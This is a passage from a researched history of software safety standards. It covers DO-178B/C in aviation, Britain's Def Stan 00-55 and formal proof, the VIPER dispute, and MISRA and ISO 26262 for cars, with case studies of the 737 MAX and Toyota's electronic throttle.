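| Nuclear, with some credit for assurance | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
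| Aviation, if level A delivers its target, per hour | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Aviation, Rushby's estimate, per hour | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |

Rushby doesn't believe the literal reading of the third row, that at most one level A program in a billion is imperfect. Software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several lesser incidents, on aircraft that had flown far fewer than a billion hours. He estimates the overall failure rate of recent software at about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test complete systems and aircraft heavily, and he thinks this could plausibly keep the chance of failure in imperfect software below 10⁻³. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives a chance of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴.

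Rushby says he is cutting corners, for example by ignoring the difference between failures per demand and failures per hour. More seriously, he infers the 10⁻⁴ from the safety record and a guess about testing, so it is not separate evidence that DO-178B works. If he has underestimated the testing, the guideline deserves less credit. For example, if one program in a hundred were imperfect and each of those failed once in 100,000 hours, the product would still be 10⁻⁷.

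The survey suggests that flawed programs may be fairly common. About 28% of respondents had worked on a system that met DO-178B but later needed a service bulletin (a manufacturer's notice to operators about a problem) or an airworthiness directive (a binding order from the FAA) because of a software-related error. Not all of these systems were at level A, and some of the errors may have been harmless. But if even a small share were dangerous, a rate of one imperfect program in 10,000 looks optimistic.

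### Objectives without recorded reasons

Rushby gives coverage testing as an example of an objective with an unrecorded intent. Its obvious purpose is to test the code thoroughly, but it also forces companies to write detailed requirements. Developers have to derive the tests from the requirements, and those tests will reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. Coverage testing also exposes leftover code that might run unexpectedly, because the tests never reach code that no requirement calls for.

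If a company offered to replace the tests with an analysis that examines the code more thoroughly, an official who considered only thoroughness would approve it, and could lose both of the other protections without noticing. A more cautious official might refuse but be unable to tell the company what else it had to show.

Elliott complains that some of DO-178B's objectives, such as coverage testing, are really specific methods, so no alternative to them is feasible.

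In 1999 Hayhurst and colleagues recommended that the FAA and industry write down what coverage testing was for. When Holloway and Graydon later reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, they refused to guess at reasons the committee had not given. The FAA's former chief scientist for software reviewed early drafts of their reconstruction.

Their reconstruction starts with level D, where the claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This claim rests on two premises, that the software's high-level requirements properly reflect what the aircraft system needs from it and that the finished program satisfies those requirements. A separate "confidence argument" covers planning, version control, quality assurance and the other processes that give people reason to trust the evidence. Level C adds detailed requirements and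 checks on the source code, level B adds more independence, and level A adds only to the confidence argument.

This fits Rushby's answer well. Developers at level A make the same claim of correctness as those at level B but give more reasons to believe it. The reconstruction still gives no basis for assigning a specific failure rate to each level.

It also shows how much DO-178C leaves to others. Because the premises are about correctness, the claim of safety follows only if the people who assess the aircraft have put everything that safety needs into the requirements and have given the software the right level. Holloway and Graydon think this is justified in aviation because it has a separate safety process. They warn that an industry whose programmers write their own requirements would be poorly served by adopting DO-178C alone. They also ask whether the safety and software processes can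 stay separate as software takes over more of the aircraft.

Where the committee had given no reason, they could only write that meeting the listed objectives was sufficient. They also had to assume that the developer's documents were complete, because no objective directly requires anyone to show that the requirements are complete. They suggest that both gaps may help explain why assessors demand different amounts of work, the leading complaint at the 1998 workshops.

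### DO-178C and its supplements

By 2004 the American and European authorities wanted DO-178B revised. Programmers had adopted techniques that it barely covered, such as generating code from graphical models, building programs from reusable "objects", and proving properties of code mathematically. A new committee first met in March 2005 and finished the revision in November 2011.

The committee was told to stay compatible with DO-178B except where the old text could not accommodate current practice or change. It corrected errors, clarified wording and revised the rules for software tools, but did not redesign the core document. It put the new techniques into three supplements, which add to or modify the core objectives for developers who use those techniques, and wrote a separate document on tools.

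This let the committee write about fast-moving techniques without reopening the parts that the industry already knew how to use, but the writing was still difficult. In slides from May 2011, before the committee had finished, Elliott describes the trouble with the supplement on object-oriented programming. Members first expected to adapt an existing handbook. After two years of little progress, new people took over, abandoned the handbook and rebuilt the supplement on the mathematical theory of data types. The committee approved it in October 2009, but some members were still attacking it a year later.

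He also gives the example of a standard component for storing data, which might offer three operations when a given program uses only two. Under DO-178B the third counts as dead code, though it is harmless and came with a well-tested component. The old guideline was based on the assumption that developers wrote all their code for one product, which made reuse difficult.

DO-178B remained in use after DO-178C was published. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular, is still optional, but an applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The FAA also let companies keep using their DO-178B processes for new software if they had already used them on a certified product, at the same level or higher, with no known deficiencies and no significant changes since. These companies could not claim to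 have met DO-178C. This spared experienced companies an expensive change, but it also meant that two new aircraft could carry software developed under guidelines written 19 years apart.

### The safety record

In the 2012 revision of his paper, Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also prevented many deaths. Crashes in which a working aircraft was flown into the ground had once accounted for half of all aviation fatalities, and warning systems that depend on software had largely ended them.

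It is hard to say how much of this DO-178B explains, since no comparable fleet flew without such a guideline. Rushby lists other likely causes: investigators examine every accident, airliners change slowly, a few experienced companies write most of the software, and aircraft makers watch those companies closely. He worried that outsourcing was weakening the last two. Among survey respondents who had never worked on a system with a serious software-related error, only 37% thought DO-178B had made a major contribution.

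According to Rushby, essentially all the software failures that did occur in flight came from bad requirements and none from programming mistakes. In 2009, for instance, false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched caused a Boeing 747 to retract the slats on the front of its wings during take-off. In the survey, however, respondents named 146 causes for the errors that had led to bulletins or directives, of which 69 concerned requirements, 32 design and 35 coding. Both accounts could be right, because Rushby relies mainly on published incident reports, while the survey also covered errors that companies fixed before they caused an incident.

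DO-178B has a safeguard for one kind of bad requirement. Designers who add a requirement that does not trace back to a higher-level one must send it to the people assessing the aircraft's safety. Only 9% of respondents said their teams did exactly this, although 23% had seen such a requirement lead to a safety-related change in the system.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed how much damage a bad requirement can do. The aircraft had a new function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. As far as the investigations showed, MCAS worked as specified. The specification had it rely on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft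 carried two, and allowed it to act again after the pilots had countered it.

More evidence that the code was correct would only have confirmed that it matched the same specification. The earlier mistake was in the safety assessment, where Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor, since no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophic condition.

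Faulty code played a smaller part. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but on most of the aircraft the display software showed the warning only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. Boeing acknowledged that the software did not meet its requirements, which is the kind of error DO-178B is meant to catch. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash, because the warning might have led mechanics to the faulty sensor.

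By Rushby's definition of perfection, MCAS was imperfect software, although someone who counts only coding errors could still say that software has not brought down an airliner. MCAS also failed far more often than Rushby's estimate allows. Airlines had 387 MAX aircraft when regulators grounded the model, less than two years after it entered service. Even if all 387 had flown 4,000 hours a year from the first day, they would have logged under 3 million hours. Two crashes in that time make a rate of at least 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 600 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition.

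## Britain's interim standard for proved software and the case against untested standards, 1989–2015

In April 1991, while the aviation committee was still writing DO-178B, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Defence Standard 00-55 for interim use. It required the ministry's suppliers to specify safety-critical software mathematically and prove that the program met the specification. This was much stronger evidence than suppliers needed under DO-178B, which came out twenty months later and did not require mathematical specifications or proofs.

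Engineers call these techniques formal methods. For the ground spoilers in the coverage-testing example, a formal specification would read:

deploy = ground AND (lever OR reverse)

The misplaced bracket, which the four coverage tests missed, turns this into "(ground AND lever) OR reverse". Trying to prove the faulty program correct fails because the two formulas give different results when the pilot selects reverse thrust in the air. Testing every combination of inputs would also expose the mistake, but a proof can cover programs with far more inputs than anyone could test.

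A proof shows only that the program meets its specification, though. If the specification is wrong, as it was for MCAS, even a perfect proof does not remove the danger.

### The draft and the objections

*The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) traces the standard to work inside the Ministry of Defence in the early 1980s. In April 1989 a defence minister told Parliament that no existing standard was adequate for safety-related software in defence equipment (Hansard, 1989). The ministry had therefore started writing its own, before the IEC began work on one for civilian industry. Asked whether formal methods would be mandatory, the minister said that would be decided through consultation.

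The draft came out later that year and was controversial. Tierney describes 00-55 as a forum in which British software engineers aired their hopes and fears, mostly about formal methods. Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, recalls a launch event for the interim standard where industry representatives queued up to say that it wouldn't work and shouldn't be tried, but had no other suggestions for improving software. Amey blames a "guru effect", in which companies with unreliable processes depend on a few gifted people, and managers ask those same people whether to adopt a method that would make their gifts less special.

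Amey had a stake in the argument too, because he worked for Praxis, which built software with formal methods. The objectors also had a point about evidence. In *Formal Methods*, Barroca and McDermid argued that the techniques were valuable in principle and could cite successful projects, including one at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, but they admitted that it is always difficult to isolate what makes a project succeed. The ministry was relying on this evidence to make formal methods compulsory in what Bradley called a large and influential industrial sector in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* (1993).

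The interim version eased the burden on suppliers somewhat by distinguishing a formal proof from a "rigorous argument". In a formal proof, every step follows by explicit rules of logic. A rigorous argument is the kind mathematicians publish in journals, and it requires far less work from skilled people.

The ministry was more cautious with the companion standard, 00-56, which covered hazard analysis and the classification of systems by how dangerous their failure would be. According to *Safety Management* (1991), the standard's writers started from a large defence contractor's existing procedures. They applied the first draft to live projects and used the lessons in the second draft.

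### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

By 1991 the ministry was already in a dispute about what counts as a proof. Its research laboratory at Malvern had designed VIPER, a simple microprocessor for uses such as aviation and nuclear plant control, intending from the start to verify it mathematically. Companies soon marketed VIPER chips as verified.

The laboratory described VIPER at several levels of detail. A complete verification would show that each description correctly implements the one above it. The laboratory gave part of this work to a group at Cambridge. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn explains how far her proofs got. In *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) examined the claim about the circuit itself.

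| Description of VIPER | What it covers | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | The effect of each instruction on memory and visible registers | Reference point for the other proofs |
| Major-state model | The sequence of events within each instruction | Shown to match the top level |
| Block model | The arithmetic unit, decoder, memory and the data passing between them | Behaviour derived, but not compared with the top level |
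| Gate-level design | The logic circuits | Not enough evidence of a proof |

The one completed match did not verify two parts of VIPER's behaviour. Both descriptions used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not check how VIPER adds or compares numbers. The top-level specification also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof against it could cover a reset.

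Cohn found minor errors in the top two descriptions, although the chips did not appear to contain them. The manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents, and they had begun making chips before she started work on the major-state model. Cohn herself swapped two line names when she turned a diagram of the block model into formulas. She derived plausible results from the faulty version before noticing the error during an unsystematic inspection.

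Charter Technologies, a company that sold development tools for VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that nobody had proved the design correct. MacKenzie wrote in *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991) that the controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". The abstract of a talk MacKenzie gave at Princeton University refers to the first litigation on that question. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no judge ruled on the question.

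Hansard (1991) records that the ministry defended the chip in May 1991, telling Parliament that it had verified VIPER by the best methods available and that nobody had found an error in the design. Given Cohn's findings, the second claim is true only if the specification does not count as part of the design. The project's own side was more careful in a foreword to the full version of Brock and Hunt's review, *The Formal Specification and Partial Verification of VIPER*. It conceded that nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device, and based its confidence on informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips.

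Any chipmaker could offer evidence of that kind. VIPER may have been an excellent processor, and the partial proofs were an achievement, but a buyer who heard only that it was "verified" would have expected much more. Likewise, a claim that software has been proved under 00-55 means little unless the supplier says which two descriptions the proof connects and what both leave out.

### From required proofs to safety arguments

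At least one project, SHOLIS, showed that suppliers could comply with the interim standard. The system tells a ship's crew whether a helicopter manoeuvre is safe in the current wind and sea. Its developers wrote the specification in the mathematical notation Z and the code in SPARK, a restricted programming language designed for proof. Amey reports that proofs about the specification exposed many subtle flaws before anyone wrote code, and that proof found more errors per hour of work than unit testing did. Sea trials and early use revealed no errors.

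Acceptance tests did find a few problems, in requirements that the formal specification did not cover. For example, the system had to keep working while someone pulled out and replaced circuit boards, and Z could not express that.

SHOLIS is evidence against the claim that 00-55 was unworkable, but it doesn't show that a typical supplier could have done the same, because the developers were specialists, and no equivalent system was built by ordinary methods for comparison.

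The full standard replaced the interim one in August 1997. The Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) changed "safety critical" software in the title to "safety related" software. It kept formal methods among its techniques but let developers tailor the requirements to the level of risk.

The ministry then declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005 and relied on 00-56, which became a goal-based standard. In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues describe the 2007 issue of 00-56 as requiring what amounts to a safety case, backed by diverse evidence. A supplier could include a mathematical proof in that evidence but no longer had to.

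This solved the problem of mandating a contested method, but it left developers with less help deciding what to do. Menon and colleagues introduced extra guidance written to fill this gap for software. Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, says that several attempts at such guidance had failed to give the ministry what it needed. Meanwhile, the obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry decided to bring it back, and a new interim version appeared in 2014, 23 years after the first. The new version dropped the approach that had made the first one famous, and Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, class it as goal-based.

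### The aviation committee's choice

According to a teaching slide by Johnson, DO-178B treated formal methods as an "alternative" and left them out of its main text on the grounds that they were not mature enough and had limited applicability to aviation. A company could still use them if it persuaded the certification office.

For the mission computer of the C-130J transport aircraft, Lockheed wrote the specification in precise tables and the code in SPARK. Amey says the code had one or two orders of magnitude fewer faults than comparable flight software, and that development cost a quarter of what Lockheed had expected. Most of the saving came from repeating fewer of the expensive tests that DO-178B requires at level A. Amey is an advocate of this approach, but Lockheed's decision to use it was commercial, and no standard required it.

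The authorities also used the time to learn about formal methods. The FAA and NASA sponsored Rushby's *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems* (1993) to supplement a chapter on the subject for the FAA's handbook.

When the committee published DO-178C in 2011, it gave formal methods their own supplement. The supplement lets a developer replace some reviews and tests with proofs if the method is sound, meaning that it never gives the result "true" for a property that might be false. A developer who replaces coverage testing must show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. These conditions in effect make explicit some of the hidden purposes of coverage testing that Rushby identified.

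On balance, the later record supports the aviation committee's refusal to make proof compulsory. The ministry was largely right about what formal methods could do, if Amey's cases are representative, but it withdrew the requirement within 14 years and did not restore it. Aviation reached a workable rule without having to withdraw one, but this took 19 years, during which each company that wanted to use proof had to negotiate its own terms. A short document on how to judge a proof, published for trial use in the 1990s, could have spared companies some of that negotiation without compelling anyone to use proof.

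The aviation committee was also inconsistent about maturity. It kept proof out of the main text because it considered the method immature, yet it made level A coverage testing compulsory. More than two decades later, Graydon and Holloway found that opinions still differed on whether that testing works and that there was little public data on the question.

### Deciding while little is known

The economist Paul David studied how early choices about typewriter keyboards, electricity supply and video recorders became hard to reverse. He argued that governments have only a "narrow window" in which a modest intervention can change the path of a technology. The window comes early, when officials know least about the alternatives, so David called them "blind giants". He advised them to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and to spend the time gathering information.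 Waiting also delays the benefits of a common choice, so it is worthwhile only while useful information keeps arriving.

The ministry in 1991 fits the description of a blind giant. It was the main customer for British defence equipment, so suppliers had to listen, but it had little evidence about how proof would perform on large projects. Its mistake did not cause lock-in, because most of the world's software developers never worked to 00-55 and the ministry could cancel it. DO-178B is a better example of lock-in, because the whole industry had built its processes around it and the committee that revised it had instructions to stay compatible.

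Committing to a standard early is sometimes right. Cabral and Kretschmer contrast Europe's preference for early standards in high-definition television and mobile phones with American policy. Europe's analogue television system lost out to digital technology, but its GSM standard for mobile phones spread around the world. Any common choice has some value when a standard's purpose is to make equipment work together, but companies gain much less from sharing a safety method that doesn't work.

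### Standards without evidence

The complaint about missing evidence extended well beyond 00-55. In *Evaluating Software Engineering Standards*, Pfleeger, Fenton and Page (1994) counted more than 250 standards and suggested that results might be disappointing because the standards codified approaches that nobody had rigorously shown to be effective. Fenton, Pfleeger and Glass made the same complaint in *Science and Substance* about new practices in general, including formal methods.

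To measure whether following a standard helps, researchers must be able to tell who followed it. Fenton and Page (1993), in *Towards the evaluation of software engineering standards*, treated standards as sets of requirements and found that compliance with most of the requirements could not be assessed objectively. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, made objective assessment part of their definition of an effective standard.

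A requirement for proof looks better than most by this test. A computer can check whether each step of a formal proof follows from the last, whereas two inspectors may disagree over whether a review was thorough. But as VIPER showed, somebody still has to judge whether the formulas describe the right thing.

Pfleeger and her colleagues also ran an industrial case study on almost two million lines of code. They concluded that small changes to how standards are written, especially those on data collection, could greatly improve what companies know about their own systems.

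### How to test a standard

Graydon and Holloway call reliance on an untested standard an experiment. Developers build the software, and people find out later whether it is safe. If nobody decides beforehand what data to collect, the experiment is unplanned, and people will probably learn nothing from it. In May 2014 they held a workshop on how to plan such experiments.

The participants found no agreed definition of a standard that works. A standard might limit the uncertainty in a safety claim or prevent particular mistakes. It might also work indirectly, by keeping incompetent firms out of the market or by giving certifiers the leverage to demand a safer design. A standard could therefore succeed even if the activities it lists do little, as long as the people enforcing it are good at their jobs. If a standard works that way, a ministry that copied the text of DO-178B but lacked the FAA's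 inspectors might get none of the benefit.

Given the record Rushby described in 2012, there are too few airliner crashes to test a software standard by comparing accident rates. Suppose a standard halves the rate of dangerous software failures, and two fleets fly the same number of hours, one with software built to the standard and one without. Researchers would need about 70 failures across the two fleets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even with enough failures, the comparison could mislead, because the more careful companies might be the ones that chose to follow the standard.

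Defects are more common than crashes, so researchers could compare those instead. But companies count defects in different ways, and Graydon and Holloway note that companies may refuse to release the figures for fear of lawsuits or of helping competitors.

Researchers can also test the techniques one at a time, by planting errors in a program and counting how many each group of volunteers finds. This can establish cause and effect, which accident records cannot. However, the volunteers are often students working on small programs, and a technique that looks weak alone may be valuable when combined with others.

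An easier option is to check something that must be true if the standard works, such as whether assessors interpret it the same way. The FAA's survey of 1998–99 had in effect done this for DO-178B, and found that certification offices often disagreed. Such a check can expose a problem, but passing it does not show that the standard improves safety.

Graydon and Holloway recommend that committees state in testable terms what their standards are meant to achieve. They also suggest a trusted broker to collect and anonymise company data. The best time to arrange this for a new standard is before publication, while some companies still work without it and can serve as a comparison.

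### Whether a demanding standard creates its own tools

Committees that wait for evidence may never get it, because companies will not train staff in a method that nobody requires, toolmakers will not invest without customers, and researchers will then have no projects to study. A demanding standard can break this circle by guaranteeing a market. Amey's guru effect strengthens the argument, since the experts who advise against a new method may be the people it would displace. SHOLIS also succeeded with tools and computers that Amey considered far inferior to those of 2004, so the tools need not be mature when a standard appears.

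The British record supports only part of this. Researchers at the University of Southampton developed SPARK in the 1980s with the ministry's sponsorship, before the interim standard existed. In 1992, Praxis delivered an air traffic information system, developed using formal specifications, to Britain's civil aviation regulator. It had about 0.75 faults per thousand lines of code, which Amey puts at nearly ten times better than comparable systems. The customer was civilian, so 00-55 did not apply. In these cases, research money and willing customers produced the results that supporters credit to a mandate.

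The skills did not spread very far either. Three of Amey's strongest examples come from his own company, and in 2004 he was still asking why most of the industry avoided formal methods. Jones and Thomas, who took part in much of this history, write in *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* that not every deployment was a complete success.

As a customer, the ministry could have created demand without a general rule. It could have required proof on a few contracts, paid for the training and compared the results with similar projects. The idea of trying out a standard first was already available. In January 1991, three months before the interim standard came out, a workshop on high-integrity software at NIST, the American standards institute, proposed a structure for the trial use of draft standards.

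## Car electronics from the MISRA guidelines to ISO 26262, 1994–2018

While the Ministry of Defence was demanding proofs from its suppliers, other parts of the British government were helping carmakers write voluntary software guidelines. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), a consortium whose members included Ford, Jaguar, Rover and Lotus, published them in November 1994. In a foreword reprinted in ISO's *Road vehicles — Development guidelines for vehicle based software* (2000), the coordinator of the government's research programme wrote that voluntary adoption had encouraged the consortium to offer real benefits instead of burdensome restrictions.

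### Guidelines meant to last ten years

The consortium thought cars needed their own guidelines partly because most drivers get little or no training. An airline pilot can practise for a computer failure in a simulator, but a driver usually first experiences one on the road. The guidelines therefore emphasised controllability, or how well a driver could keep control of the car after a failure. Developers gave each system an integrity level from 1 to 4, and higher levels required more rigorous development.

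The guidelines left out the reasons for some recommendations to save space, but MISRA published the background in eight research reports in February 1995. A developer who wanted to replace a recommended method could look up what it was for, which was often impossible with DO-178B.

According to Phaedrus Systems' *MISRA-Guidelines and the early history of MISRA*, the consortium intended the guidelines to last about ten years and fill the gap until IEC 61508 appeared. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems across industry, and the IEC published its seven parts between 1998 and 2000. The MISRA guidelines applied the standard's emerging principles to cars several years before the IEC finished it.

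Some companies also worked from the drafts. *Go Beyond System Functional Testing To Ensure Safety* (2014) describes a supplier that developed an electronic throttle using parts of the MISRA guidelines and a draft of IEC 61508, then numbered IEC 1508. The throttle had two processors and mechanical fail-safes. *Automotive Software Engineering Using the MISRA Guidelines* (Ward and Kendall, 2000) describes a British carmaker that used the guidelines when buying an electronic system from an American supplier. A buyer can make a voluntary guideline binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

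A carmaker in the late 1990s could therefore claim to have followed its industry's guidelines or a draft of a general standard. The United States required neither claim. The National Academies' *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics* explains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, did not prescribe or certify particular design approaches, safety analyses or test methods. European regulators did require evidence of certain tests and analyses.

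In 2000 ISO adopted the MISRA text as a technical report, ISO/TR 15497, and changed little except the references. Carmakers could then cite an ISO document, but because it was a technical report, it contained no requirements.

### From IEC 61508 to ISO 26262

IEC 61508 required more than the MISRA guidelines did. Developers had to identify every way a product could stop performing its safety functions, estimate how likely and how harmful each was, and assign an integrity level. A carmaker could claim to meet IEC 61508, but it had been written with other products in mind. The chipmaker Renesas says the standard did not suit an industry with many suppliers and constant pressure on space, weight and cost, and that companies had trouble justifying their deviations from it.

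The German car industry began working on the problem after the German edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 2001. Ross, who belonged to the group of carmakers and suppliers that began drafting a version for cars, describes the work in *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles* (2016). The group drew up the first outlines in 2004 and worked out details with French colleagues. An international committee first met in Berlin in 2005, with the largest delegations from Germany and France. The participants had hoped for a lean standard, but the result had ten parts and about 1,000 requirements.

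Companies started preparing for ISO 26262 long before it was finished. Japanese researchers began studying it in 2005, according to JARI's *Joint research activity for ISO 26262*. In 2008 Bosch, Daimler and BMW backed a project to simplify development under the coming standard, according to a company release titled *The idea of ISO26262 for functional safety*. ISO released a public draft in 2009. Many carmakers and suppliers, including some that met with the National Academies committee, had already indicated that they would follow the standard while the final draft was still out for ballot. The committee wrote that nobody could yet say whether the standard would make cars safer.

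Following a draft had risks because the text could still change. Ekkehard Helmig, a German lawyer writing for the conference organiser IQPC, describes a passage in the final draft on how independent the reviewers of a safety-related system should be, with requirements that depended on the system's highest integrity level. He calls the passage crucial but could not find it in the published guidance.

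ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in November 2011. It covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Carmakers could then claim to meet a full international standard written for cars. Automotive IQ's *Car safety* notes that manufacturers adopted it quickly although no government had required it.

### How ISO 26262 sets an integrity level

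Under ISO 26262, engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation. They then rate severity (how badly it could hurt someone), exposure (how often cars are in that situation) and controllability (how likely drivers and others are to avoid the harm).

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
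| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | 90–99% can |
| 3 | Death, or injuries with survival uncertain | 1–10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | More than 10% of driving time | – |

A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Adding the ratings gives the same answer. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total means that only ordinary quality management is needed. Of the 36 possible combinations, one gives level D and half give no integrity level.

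Suppose an electronic throttle could open fully by itself in normal traffic. The resulting crash could kill someone, so the severity is S3. Cars spend much of their time in traffic, so the exposure is E4. If the engineers think fewer than 90% of drivers would stop the car safely, the controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, so the throttle needs level D.

Suppose a colleague argues that 95% of drivers would brake. That changes C3 to C2 and lowers the throttle to level C, although the design is the same. If the colleague persuaded the others that 99% would stop safely, the throttle would drop to level B.

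At level D, the standard highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, meaning a second channel that can do the job if the first fails. At level C it only recommends this, and at levels A and B it makes no recommendation either way. One opinion about drivers can therefore influence whether the car gets a second channel.

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. If each driver in a test has the same chance of stopping safely, 29 successes in 29 attempts would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that at least 90% of drivers can do it. A claim of 99% would require 299 successes in a row. But volunteers on a test track may expect something to go wrong, while drivers on the road usually don't. Van Eikema Hommes thought the exposure and controllability ratings both needed more experimental data. She also suggested grading software by severity alone, as DO-178C does.

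Helmig is harsher, calling the ratings inevitably subjective and arbitrary. He points out that the standard assumes a representative driver who is not tired and obeys the traffic rules. He argues that later reviews cannot correct a wrong assumption about drivers because they provide no way to confirm or refute it.

### What investigators found in Toyota's throttle

Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with an electronic system on the 2002 Camry. The MISRA guidelines, their ISO reprint and IEC 61508 were available by then, but American law did not require Toyota to use any of them.

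In August 2009 a Lexus made by Toyota accelerated to more than 100 miles per hour near San Diego and crashed, killing all four people in it. Investigators blamed a floor mat that had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled cars over floor mats and later over sticking pedals, but some people suspected the electronics, and in 2010 NHTSA asked NASA to examine them.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes two ways in which the electronics might open the throttle wide without leaving a fault code. Two precise electrical faults could together mimic a driver pressing the pedal, or a software fault in the main processor could open the throttle without the monitoring system detecting it. NASA's engineers found that a "tin whisker", a hair-like crystal, had caused the first of the two electrical faults in one pedal, but they found no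 sign of the second in customers' cars. They analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and found no software defect that could by itself cause unintended acceleration.

Complaints to NHTSA were also weak evidence against an electronic cause. They rose after publicity about unintended acceleration, but not consistently when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. NASA cautioned that voluntary complaints may not give accurate rates. NHTSA officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Sudden acceleration in Toyota vehicles not an electronic issue, U.S. study finds*) that about two-thirds of 58 closely examined cases seemed to involve a driver pressing the wrong pedal.

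NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported, but that its failure to find proof did not rule them out. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further, announcing that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period.", as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. Toyota also went further, saying its system was well designed and well tested to ensure that such acceleration "cannot occur".

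NASA's engineers had looked for a particular kind of failure and not found it, which did not support Toyota's claim that the failure was impossible. Their study also excluded the standards and processes Toyota used to manage hazards, which would have been an important part of any argument that the system was well designed.

The U.S. Department of Transportation said NHTSA was considering rules to require a brake override in every car, so that pressing the brake would close the throttle, and was planning broad research on electronic controls. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to see how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

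### The evidence in Bookout v. Toyota

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a 2005 Camry that had crashed on a motorway exit in 2007. The driver, Jean Bookout, was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake and braked too late.

The plaintiffs blamed the throttle's electronics and software. Koopman (2014) sets out their case in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*. Koopman, one of their two software experts, had not seen the source code, but the other, Michael Barr, led a team that had. The two experts told the jury that a single flipped bit in memory could leave the throttle open by stopping one of the main processor's programs, called "Task X" in the public record.

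The fail-safe meant to catch this failure compared the brake signals in two processors, but it might not act until the brake pedal changed position. A driver who was already braking when the throttle opened might have had to take her foot completely off the brake to trigger the fail-safe. The car also had two pedal sensors as a check on each other, but both signals went through the same input block on one chip, where a single fault could corrupt both.

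Koopman also disputed part of NASA's reasoning. NASA had credited the car with memory that detects and corrects flipped bits, apparently because Toyota had told it so, but trial testimony indicated that the 2005 Camry's working memory had no such protection. NASA's published analysis also did not cover the software in the monitoring chip. NASA's failure to find a software cause was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed in 2011.

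Toyota's expert testified that no realistic fault in the throttle explained the crash, and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. Toyota could also cite extensive tests, including about 11 million hours on software modules. Even if module tests counted as driving, 11 million hours without a failure would, by the zero-failure formula, only support a claim that the failure rate was below about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Toyota built about 430,000 Camrys a year. If owners drove each of those cars for an hour a day, they would drive about 157 million hours a year, and that rate would allow up to about 43 failures in that time.

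Koopman's own estimate has similar limits. He took published failure rates for chips, assumed that 2% of faults are dangerous, and calculated about 31 dangerous hardware faults a year in the same number of Camrys. He acknowledged that the fail-safes would catch some of these faults but did not say how many. If they caught nearly all of them, there might be less than one uncontrolled acceleration a year.

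The jury awarded the plaintiffs $3 million. LDRA's *The Soft Side of Functional Safety* reports that it found Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard". Toyota settled before the jury considered punitive damages, and still denies that its throttle system was flawed.

The software evidence may not have decided the case. The car left about 150 feet of skid marks, which suggested that Bookout was braking hard while the engine was still driving it. The plaintiffs' lawyer said Toyota "couldn't explain those away" (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013).

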